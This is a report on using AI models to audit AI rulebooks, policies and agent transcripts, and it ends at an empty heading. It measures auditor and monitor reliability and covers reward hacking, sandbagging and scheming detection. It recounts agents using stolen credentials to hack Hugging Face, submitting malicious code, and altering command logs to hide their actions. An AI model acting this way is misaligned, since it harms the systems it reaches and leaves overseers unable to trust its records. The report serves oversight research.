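# Using AI to audit the rules, policies and logs of AI systems, and whether each added layer of checking adds assurance

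## What an AI-assisted audit checks and what assurance means

AI-assisted auditing uses AI models to examine the documents and records by which people govern other AI systems. These range from rulebooks, in which a developer writes down how its model should behave, to logs of what an AI agent did. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Developers audit their own systems in this way, and outside evaluators and regulators audit other people's. The checker is itself an AI system and makes mistakes, a problem that auditing in general has in a milder form, so somebody must decide how far to rely on it and whether a further check would increase confidence.

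### Audit and assurance

Auditing had a fairly settled vocabulary long before AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies the audit criteria. Criteria are requirements of any sort, such as a law, a contract or a company's own policy. Evidence is any verifiable record or statement relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings of conformity or nonconformity, then weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition in May, and the main changes concern remote auditing.

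An audit without a criterion is just reading. Someone who reads an agent's log and says the agent behaved carelessly has evidence and an opinion, but nobody knows what would have counted as passing.

Independence is part of the definition too. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces the definition with a note that auditors are not responsible for the thing they audit. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers the term "evaluation" when a product team examines its own product. He also points out that an audit produces information, and that other people have to act on it before anyone is held to account.

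In accounting, under the Australian standard in *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that is meant to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the subject matter. In engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, and adds that assurance is by definition about a claim. Taken together, these definitions describe assurance as justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that someone else can check.

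Assurance requires a specific claim. Reporting only that "we audited the logs with AI" gives no assurance of anything. A report could instead claim that "in these transcripts, from these dates, no agent used a password that we had not issued to it", and a reader could then ask what supports that claim.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading AI companies, graded largely by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At the lowest level, which they regarded as the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on information that the company supplies. At the highest level, auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

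### Governance artefacts and the questions to ask of them

A governance artefact is a document or record that people use to govern an AI system. An audit can sensibly check different things in different kinds of artefact.

An audit of a rulebook such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, checks whether the text is coherent. This means checking whether a model could obey all the rules at once, or whether two of them require opposite things in the same situation. Unlike other audits, this one compares the document with itself rather than with an outside standard.

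An auditor checks whether safety policies, system cards and compliance files meet outside requirements. A safety policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, states what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. A system card describes a model's tests and risks at release, as Anthropic's did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. A compliance file contains what a law or standard calls for, such as the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems. Any of these documents can meet its requirement even if nobody carries out the procedures it describes, so passing this check provides less assurance than it may seem to.

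Auditors can easily leave unclear which version of a document they checked. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists the version numbers and dates of the company documents it draws on. One of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026*, has an update dated 26 May 2026, the day version 3.3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. If an auditor cites only "the February report", readers can't tell whether she read the original or the updated text.

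An audit of logs checks whether they show that the agents followed the rule, so the auditor needs both the rule and the logs. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's published account is itself an example of the last kind of artefact, the audit or investigation report. For these, the auditor checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

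*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits another way, as audits of governance, of security or of the model itself. It divides each into three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. According to Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, most experts expect people to define the standards and interpret the results while AI does the large-scale checking in between. In terms of the three steps, the AI would collect evidence and make a first judgement of it.

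### What an auditor model does

An auditor model is an AI model that examines a governance artefact or another model and reports its findings. Given a log, it can classify the text as a breach or not, cite the lines that support the classification, and summarise the events. It can also investigate by searching other files, running code, and following a name from one log to the next. An investigator agent is an auditor model that chooses its own steps and tools over a long examination.

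Some of these jobs are easier to check than others. A person can look up a citation in a minute, but someone who has only the summary of a very long log cannot tell whether it leaves out the one event that mattered.

Some auditor models produce evidence as well as read it. Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model plays out scenarios with the model under test by sending messages, making up tools, simulating their results, and rolling the conversation back to try a different approach. A second model, the judge, then scores the resulting logs for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic uses the word "auditor" only for the first model, but both are auditor models in the sense above, and the judge's work is closer to an audit of existing logs. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect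 Petri*, comes with more than 170 ready-made starting instructions. Anthropic says that doing the same job by hand often means building the environments, running the models, reading the logs and aggregating the results.

People fall behind on the reading. Many of METR's logs ran to millions of tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). Even if the logs had averaged only one million tokens each, they would have come to nearly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than thirty years of working days to get through them. METR's team had three people and six days on OpenAI's premises. Rulebooks are shorter, but a search for contradictions has to compare rules with one another, and 200 rules make 19,900 pairs.

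Shark goes further, claiming that AI neither tires nor overlooks details. But one of METR's analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators did not realise it for some time. METR's experience still supports using AI to handle large volumes of material, since it judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time. Because an auditor model can make such mistakes, anyone who uses one needs to know how often it is wrong and in which direction.

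### Four measures of error

Suppose experts review 1,000 logs by hand and find that 50 contain a real breach and 950 do not. Their answers are the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case, established independently of the checker being tested. The tool is then run on the same logs. It flags 45 of the 50 breaches, so its detection rate is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. It also flags 19 of the 950 logs without a breach, so its false alarm rate is 2%.

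The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. By itself, it is a poor guide to how many of the flags are wrong. In this example, 19 of the tool's 64 flags were mistaken, or about 30%.

Ground truth needs to be independent of the tool's flags. If the experts had read only the logs the tool flagged, they could have counted its false alarms but would have missed the five breaches it didn't flag. Many informal trials of auditor models have this defect, because reviewing flags comes naturally and reading hundreds of apparently clean logs is tedious.

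### Finding problems and certifying their absence

An auditor can use the same tool in two different ways. She can use it to find problems, with each flag pointing to a passage that a person can read. A poor tool wastes time and misses problems, but any finding that a person confirms by reading the passage is sound, however unreliable the tool. She can also conclude from a lack of flags that there are no problems. There is then no passage to check, so the reliability of her conclusion depends entirely on the tool's miss rate.

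For a single log the arithmetic is short:

odds of a breach after silence = odds before × miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

With the rates above, the multiplier is 0.10 ÷ 0.98, or roughly a tenth. If a log had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a breach and the tool flags nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 970. If the tool missed 60% of breaches instead, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 160. Without a measured miss rate, nobody can say how much the lack of a flag lowers the chance. A claim that there are no breaches also tends to cover a whole archive, and the small remaining chances add up across its logs.

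OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows both uses at once. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system checked tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for such things as coherent scheming, where an agent covertly pursues a plan of its own. The monitor did well at finding problems, flagging every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others. The absence of highest-level alerts is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison with employee reports can't establish how much. Employees report what they notice, so their reports are ground truth for conspicuous misbehaviour but would miss an agent that schemed competently.

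Even a tool that found every problem in the logs an auditor received could not find problems in logs she did not receive. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and say that at high levels of assurance the auditor must confirm that the company has left out nothing material.

Accountants have long distinguished between negative and positive conclusions. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a Kenyan accountancy institute's guide to a standard for checking sustainability reports, explains that a "limited assurance" engagement ends in a negative conclusion, roughly "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the statement is wrong". A "reasonable assurance" engagement involves more extensive procedures and ends in a positive conclusion that the statement is right. An auditor model with an unmeasured miss rate cannot support a positive conclusion, though readers may still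 think it has given one. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors have.

### The regress of oversight

An imperfect checker can itself be checked. Each checker, human or machine, whose output the next one reviews or relies on is a layer, and the regress of oversight is the problem that every layer seems to need another before anyone can trust it. Shark asks, "who audits the auditor?" A second checker can catch what the first missed, as a second proofreader does. But it is also one more system to trust, with errors of its own, and if the two checkers learned from similar data they may well miss the same things. METR's analysis agents, for instance, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack.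 Human institutions face the regress as well. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with government approval of its standards, but this leaves the question of who checks the new body. How much a further layer adds depends on how far its failures overlap with those of the layer below, and the chain can stop only at a check that does not itself need another.

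### The running example: 10,000 transcripts and one rule

Suppose a company has AI agents working on its internal software and has kept 10,000 transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one agent's run: its inputs, actions, outputs and, where available, its written reasoning. Under the company's policy, agents may use only the credentials they were given (passwords, keys or tokens that open a system). An auditor has to establish whether the agents followed this rule.

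The rule is the criterion, and the transcripts are most of the evidence. The auditor will also want the list of credentials the company issued for each run, because a transcript may not show them. To report a finding, the auditor would name the transcript, quote the step where the agent used a key, and show that the key was not on the list.

Even a rule this plain leaves some cases unclear. An agent that opens a configuration file, sees a database password and does nothing with it hasn't broken the rule, if "use" is read literally. If an agent asks another agent for a key and receives one, it is less clear whether the key was "given" in the sense the rule intends. METR encountered a similar problem. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode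 did not make clear that the act was malicious. A second analysis agent, asked to review the matter, replied that the first might have overstated the concern because the other agents had approved. An auditor who wants consistent answers from 10,000 transcripts should therefore write down beforehand that only the company can give a credential, and that another agent's consent does not count.

The simplest arrangement has two layers: an auditor model reads all 10,000 transcripts, and a person reads whatever it flags. That is enough to produce a list of breaches with evidence for each. If the company wants a signed statement that no agent broke the rule, it needs more checking, because no person reads the transcripts the model passed.

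## Checking rulebooks, policies and compliance documents

An auditor using a model to check a policy does better to split it into single requirements than to ask whether the whole document is sound, which may produce a fluent opinion that nobody can check. She marks which requirements she can settle from the text alone and which need judgement. The model then tests each requirement separately and cites the passage and evidence it relied on for every finding. This procedure works for rulebooks, compliance files and audit reports, though it tends to go wrong at a different point in each.

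### Splitting a document into requirements

Suppose the company with the 10,000 transcripts adds a sentence to its rule on credentials: "An agent that finds any other credential should report it promptly, unless it has expired." The policy now has two requirements, one about using credentials and one about reporting them. The new one applies only if an agent has found a credential, and it makes an exception for expired ones. Two careful readers could interpret "promptly" differently. The new requirement also says "should", whereas the older rule is a plain prohibition. If a model judges both sentences together, it can return a single "compliant" that doesn't show which requirement it covers.

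Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a pipeline that uses language models to split policy documents into separate rules. It cuts the text into paragraphs, and a model turns each paragraph into records with fixed fields: who must act, what they must do, under what conditions, with what exceptions, and what evidence the clause specifies. A second model call checks each record for faults, such as an exception that contradicts the requirement, and a third repairs them. Each record links to its source passage. The researchers also tried working from single sentences, which lost the surrounding qualifiers, and from overlapping windows of text, which produced the same rule several times.

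A model then marks whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test and where the evidence would be, for example in logs, configuration files or access records. Of 427 distinct rules from several regulations and standards, 58.8% had such a test. The share was 85.7% for the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health-records law, but only 33.3% for Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems. An auditor who checked only the testable rules would skip two thirds of those from the AI Act articles, so the remaining rules also belong in the audit report, labelled as matters of judgement.

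The splitting step can also miss requirements without anyone noticing. For the AI Act, the pipeline produced at least one rule for only 55% (±20 percentage points) of the passages in which human annotators had found rules. For three other documents, the figure was between 71% and 76%. Later steps can't find breaches of requirements that are missing from the list. If breaches are spread evenly across the requirements and the auditor model detects 90% of the breaches it looks for, a list that covers 55% of the requirements lowers the overall detection rate to about 50%.

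Datla and colleagues say their rules closely match human work. That is fair for locating the right passages but doubtful for the content. Compared field by field, the pipeline's records averaged only 0.24 to 0.30 for similarity to the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap, but the researchers also report that the pipeline repeatedly dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, and blurred the distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". In the example above, reading "should" as "shall" would make every late report a breach.

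A person should therefore compare the list with the document before testing begins. This is practical because the researchers estimate that experienced annotators need five to eight minutes to write a rule from scratch, which comes to less than seven hours for the 51 rules from the AI Act.

The pipeline can also translate rules into logical constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The solver flags places where one rule requires what another forbids. It finds only contradictions that the translation into logic preserves, and many conflicts in a rulebook for AI models are not of this kind. Related formal methods can check the order of events in a log.

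### Contradictions and gaps in rulebooks

"Assume best intentions" and "avoid causing harm" conflict only when somebody asks for something that could be innocent or dangerous. An auditor can't find such conflicts by comparing the wording of the principles, and has to generate cases and see what models do with them.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write user requests that pitted the values in each pair against each other. In one request, which sets task adherence against business optimisation, the user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made versions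 in which the user leans towards one of the two values. This gave more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of which differed enough from one another to be worth keeping.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value in the pair. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure. The maximum is 3, which occurs when half the models' answers score 0 and half score 6. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high, which guarantees that at least two models were three or more points apart. In more than 70,000 scenarios, behaviour diverged substantially across most of the models.

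Disagreement between companies' models is weak evidence about any one rulebook, because the companies have different rules. A more informative test used only OpenAI's Model Spec and five OpenAI models. Three AI graders (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the full Spec, a scenario and a reply, and judged whether the reply complied. The researchers looked for scenarios in which the majority of graders flagged all five replies as non-compliant or ambiguous. If five quite different replies all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy in that scenario.

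The graders flagged all five replies in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. An auditor with time to read a few hundred cases should start with those where the models disagree. Each case is only a lead, though, because five models can share a failing and the graders can be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues read examples, they found some real conflicts. In one, giving the information breached the safety rules, and refusing breached the instruction to assume best intentions. In another, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, two replies took opposite stances and both failed the requirement of an objective point of view, which the Spec had not defined precisely enough to apply.

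A gap in the rules shows up as replies that vary widely but all pass. One user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested safer forms of self-protection, while others only refused. The graders passed every reply because the Spec gave no basis for preferring the more helpful ones.

An audit that looks only at cases where models disagree will miss any conflict that all of them resolve the same way. The five OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers thought this breached the Spec's promise to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, though a reader who gives more weight to the Spec's rules on factual accuracy could defend the refusal. An audit should therefore include some cases where the models agree.

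The three graders agreed moderately with one another. They flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of 5,000 replies, and any two of them gave the same verdict between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. The average agreement was 72%, compared with the 52% expected if they had flagged replies at random at about these rates. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The headline result depends heavily on how the graders' votes are combined. If one grader's objection is enough to fail a reply, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five replies failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

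Most of the disputes came from different readings of the Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One grader passed the reply because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Such a dispute is a finding in an audit of the rulebook, because it shows which sentence needs rewriting, but it is measurement error in an audit of the model's behaviour. Agreement between graders does not prove that a rule is clear, since they can share a mistake.

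### Literal readings and vague rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested in *SpecEval* whether companies' models follow the companies' own rules. They set a low bar, which was that a company's model should satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and generated 20 test prompts per statement, 2,360 in all. Anthropic's models satisfied the company's rules in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

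These figures are a limited basis for judging the companies. The researchers picked prompts to draw out both good and bad replies, so OpenAI's score does not mean that its models break the rules in a quarter of ordinary conversations. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, and Anthropic's came from its 2023 constitution, which the company has since replaced. A model that grades its own replies leniently would score well, although averaging over three companies' graders gave similar results.

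The study's most useful case for an auditor is a rule in OpenAI's Spec that told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer a disclaimer and only generic advice. Graders failed replies that gave CPR instructions, even though CPR would prevent the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blamed both the graders' overly literal reading and the rule's wording. An auditor who read the flagged replies would have found the badly drafted rule, whereas one who only counted violations would have reported that the models ignore emergencies.

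An auditor can decide in advance how literally graders should read the rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from courts, which have conventions for interpreting unclear laws. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open models judge replies from real conversations against them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the cases. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%. On the five most disputed rules, telling all the graders to use the same convention, such as reading narrowly by the words or broadly by the purpose, generally reduced disagreement, though some conventions helped much more than others. Audit criteria should therefore include instructions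 for interpreting each rule.

He and colleagues also tried rewording the rules. They had one model judge each case under twelve different reading conventions and measured how far the verdicts split, using entropy. If *p* is the share of readings that find the reply compliant, then

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This measure is 0 when all twelve readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of eleven to one gives 0.41. The rule that a reply "must minimize overall threats to humanity" also averaged 0.41. After a model reworded the rule as a duty to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.03.

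Rewording can also change what a rule demands. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the reworded version said replies "must not promote or condone" them. Entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03, but at least some of the new agreement may have come from the reworded rule requiring less. A reply containing only a cake recipe obeys the new version but arguably breaks the original. Most of the seven people who compared the texts, however, saw no substantial change in meaning. An auditor can use a model to propose clearer wording, but the rule's owner has to decide whether it still expresses the rule they intended.

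### Rulebooks that explain instead of prescribing

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mainly on judgement. Most of it describes factors for Claude to weigh in reaching "more holistic judgments" and explains the reasoning behind them. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. In announcing it, Anthropic conceded that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but argued that such rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, and the CPR case supports this argument.

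Instructions to weigh factors are still harder to audit than fixed rules. If a rule says "never do X", a single reply that does X is a breach. If the document says to weigh privacy against helpfulness, two opposite replies to the same request may both comply, so disagreement between models no longer points to a fault in the text. To report a breach, the auditor would have to show that no reasonable weighing of the factors could have produced the reply. Her grader has to exercise the same judgement it is supposed to check, and the passage it cites will often support either answer.

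An auditor can still run ordinary checks on parts of such a document. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also defines terms, ranks priorities, gives examples and separates strong duties from weak ones. An auditor can test whether the examples respect the ranking, whether the text uses its defined terms consistently, and whether two hard constraints could conflict. For the broad principles, she could give several graders the same reply and report how many found it defensible, which is more informative than a forced pass or fail.

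A model may not follow its rulebook, even if the rulebook is coherent. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on the standing plain-language instructions that developers give to models. They found contradictory claims about whether such instructions reliably control behaviour, and warned that policies that rely on inspecting the instructions can give a false sense of control. Showing that a model follows its rulebook therefore requires tests or logs, even when an audit finds no faults in the text.

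### Compliance files and outside requirements

An auditor who uses a model to check a compliance file against a law needs to know how well the model applies that law. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured this for the EU's AI Act. Companies seldom publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, for purposes such as exam proctoring and credit scoring. A third of the excerpts were meant to show compliance and the rest a violation. Three members of a six-person team of lawyers, law graduates and law students read each excerpt and rated, from 1 to 5, how probable it was that the system complied with one article of the Act. These ratings served as the ground truth. Ten AI models did the same task.

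Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts most closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 against the median expert. It was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. This is sensible for a researcher comparing models, but if an auditor treats 4 as a pass and 3 as a fail, a one-point difference can change the result. Gemini's ratings were off by almost half a point on average.

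The experts did not agree especially well with each other. They scored 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, and Marino and colleagues call this too low for strong conclusions. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. These scores are not evidence that the best model, at 0.863, agrees with lawyers better than lawyers agree with each other. The model was compared with the median of the three experts' ratings, which cancels out individual quirks, whereas alpha compares the individual experts. A fair comparison would score each expert against the median of the others.

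The direction of the errors matters at least as much as their size. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts did in 54.2% of excerpts and lower in only 1.7%. A model this lenient is still useful for finding problems, but if it finds none, that gives almost no grounds for certifying a file. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but also agreed less with the experts.

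All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although the experts' disagreement limits how much a higher score would mean. A bigger difference from a real audit is that each excerpt dealt with a single article, so the test did not show whether a model would detect contradictory statements far apart in a long file, or a missing annex that is required. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to get a good assessment from the model that will read it.

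### Repeated runs and stated reasons

Repeating a check is an easy way to gain confidence in its verdict. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this with four models that judged the output of two human-resources applications, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. The models answered yes-or-no questions taken from the applications' instructions. Each model judged each of 320 outputs 90 times, and on average a model's repeated verdicts agreed with one another more than 99% of the time.

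The judge's reasons were much less stable. Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each justification, grouped the runs that cited the same evidence, and measured the share of runs in the largest group. When the question was whether a text kept to its word limit, the share was 19% in one application and 30% in the other. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. When a question asked the judge to find named items in the text, such as examples of projects, the share was above 90%. For questions of tone and style it ranged from 35% to 83%, but those figures are harder to interpret because the method can count two phrasings of the same reason as different reasons.

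The study did not measure whether the verdicts were correct. A judge that always answered yes would agree with itself 100% of the time. The models also ran at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize variation in their output, so near-identical verdicts are to be expected. Repeating a run can expose an unstable check, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code to check everything it can verify and reserving models for questions of meaning. The tests used instructions for office software, but the advice applies easily to policy documents. In a compliance file, code can confirm that the required headings exist, the version numbers match and every quotation in a finding appears word for word in the source.

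In the study, agreement among a small model's verdicts fell to 88.6% on a question that combined several constraints, which is a reason to split a document so that each question covers one requirement. Shergadwala also left out conditional instructions of the form "if X, do Y", because when Y is absent, a judge cannot tell whether the application ignored the rule or X never happened. The invented rule about reporting credentials has this form. If a transcript contains no report, the agent may have found something and not reported it, or found nothing to report, so the auditor needs separate evidence of what it found.

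### Audit reports written by a model

Checking that a quotation exists will catch invented quotations, but not real ones that are unrelated to the claim. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested for this failure by keeping the audit task fixed and changing only the evidence.

An auditor model wrote structured reports on 60 passages from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and governance documents. It reported on each passage under ten conditions, producing 600 reports in all. In each report, the model had to identify the issues in the passage, quote the relevant words, cite items from the evidence supplied and state its confidence. In one condition it received only the passage. In another it also received "surface evidence", key sentences that a simple word-matching program had picked out of the passage. Five conditions each supplied one type of evidence from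 inside a second, smaller model as it processed text, such as labels for patterns of internal activity or the words it rated most likely partway through its computation. Of the remaining three conditions, one supplied a combined package of internal evidence, one supplied that package with the surface evidence, and one supplied a combined package belonging to a different passage.

Human reviewers wrote a reference answer for each passage before seeing any reports. They then scored the 240 reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding is how closely a report ties its main claims to concrete words in the passage. A low score is good for misuse of evidence.

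| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal, combined | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When internal evidence replaced surface evidence, the reports stayed about as correct, but grounding fell from 4.52 to 3.25 and was worse in 53 of the 60 cases. The average number of citations per report rose from 3.9 to 10.1, so anyone who judged quality by the number of citations would have preferred the worse-grounded reports. Reports based on both types of evidence were the most useful, but Yoo cautions that the mixture may not be the reason, because the combined package held about 23 items, compared with 3 for surface evidence alone.

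This is not evidence against looking inside a model when auditing the model itself. Here the auditor had to explain what a policy passage meant and could read the passage directly, so another model's internal activity could add little.

The wrong-case condition matters most to anyone who relies on such reports. The auditor model was given evidence from another case without being told, and cited it about as often as genuine evidence, 9.7 times per report. All 60 reports received the worst possible score for misuse of evidence. Yet 39 of them were largely correct about the passage, scoring 4 out of 5, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. For example, the report on a passage about confidentiality and complaint handling, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, got the confidentiality duty partly right while citing evidence about transparency from a different case.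 A reader who checked the report's conclusion against the passage could have approved it without noticing that the evidence was irrelevant. An automatic check that each cited item existed in the evidence package would also have passed it.

Two reviewers scored the same 20 cases, and their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.88 for misuse, 0.50 for grounding and only 0.25 for correctness. The finding that the model misused evidence is therefore solid, but the count of 39 largely correct reports could change with different reviewers. The auditor was also a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which is far weaker than the best models of 2026. Yoo tested no other model, and a stronger one might notice the mismatch, so the rate of 39 in 60 is not a reliable estimate for a current tool.

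The swap is easy to repeat with any tool. The auditor takes a file on which the model has already reported, replaces the evidence with material in the same format from another file, and runs the model again without telling it about the swap. The finding should change, or the model should report that the evidence does not fit. She also needs to rerun the model with the original evidence to see how much the report varies when nothing has changed. For the credential rule, she could swap in the list of credentials issued for a different run. If the model still reports that every key the agent used was on the list, it did not compare the keys with the list.

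She has to swap the evidence that the conclusion depends on. In Yoo's experiment the passage stayed in place, so a correct conclusion could stay the same after the swap for a good reason, and only the citations showed the fault.

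## Checking logs and transcripts

To check whether agents followed a rule, an auditor has to examine their transcripts. She defines the breach, decides what the auditor model will see, has it score every transcript, and chooses the score above which a transcript is flagged. People then read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the others. This is difficult mostly because breaches are rare. If only a few transcripts in a thousand contain one, even an accurate model will usually flag more transcripts without a breach than with one.

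### Defining the breach

The definition has to settle borderline cases before the model starts checking logs. For the credential rule, it could define a violation as the agent opening a system with a password, key or token that the company had not issued for that run. It should also list near misses that don't count, such as seeing a password without using it. It should state whether a failed attempt counts, because two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an agent "used" a stolen key that the system rejected.

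METR had to make these choices for MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset it published in October 2025 for measuring how well auditor models read agent logs. The dataset focuses on reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR counted attempts at misbehaviour as well as successes, partly because it was often unclear what success would mean.

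METR's instructions to the auditor models listed what counts as reward hacking, such as altering the scoring script, and what does not, such as approximations that the task allows, but they were still too loose. The main tests compared transcripts containing one kind of misbehaviour with harmless ones. When METR added transcripts containing other kinds, false alarms rose, because models looking for reward hacking also tended to flag sandbagging, and vice versa. A company's archive can contain any kind of misbehaviour, so an auditor should expect the models to flag some real problems under the wrong rule.

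### Choosing what the model sees

An agent's written reasoning can be essential evidence. When METR hid the reasoning from the auditor models, the models detected less sandbagging but about as much reward hacking, although few of the reward-hacking transcripts had visible reasoning to hide. The difference probably arises because reward hacking is visible in the agent's code, while the reasoning may be the only trace of a decision not to try.

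Long transcripts also have to be split up. METR split each one into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk, so that the model's input always included the task. This works if the breach fits inside a chunk. If an agent finds a key early on and uses it several chunks later, the later chunk contains a login but no sign of where the key came from. To check the credential rule, the auditor can attach the list of issued credentials to every chunk.

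Some breaches are spread over several transcripts. For example, one agent might copy a password into a shared file, and another might retrieve it in a different run. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across several, but that simply giving an agent a large collection to search does not scale. For credentials, a partial remedy that takes little compute is to search the whole archive with ordinary code for any key that appears in more than one run.

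The auditor should be wary of the agent's own account of its work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI. One problem they identified is that people who review an agent's code also read its explanation and tend to accept the stated intent. An auditor model could make the same mistake, so it is safer if it scores the agent's actions before seeing the agent's summary.

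She should also find out whether the agents could have altered the log, because no auditor model can make up for a log that misrepresents what they did. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) cites a finding that some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face developed ways to make a record of computer commands show actions other than the ones they took.

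### How well models detected misbehaviour in MALT

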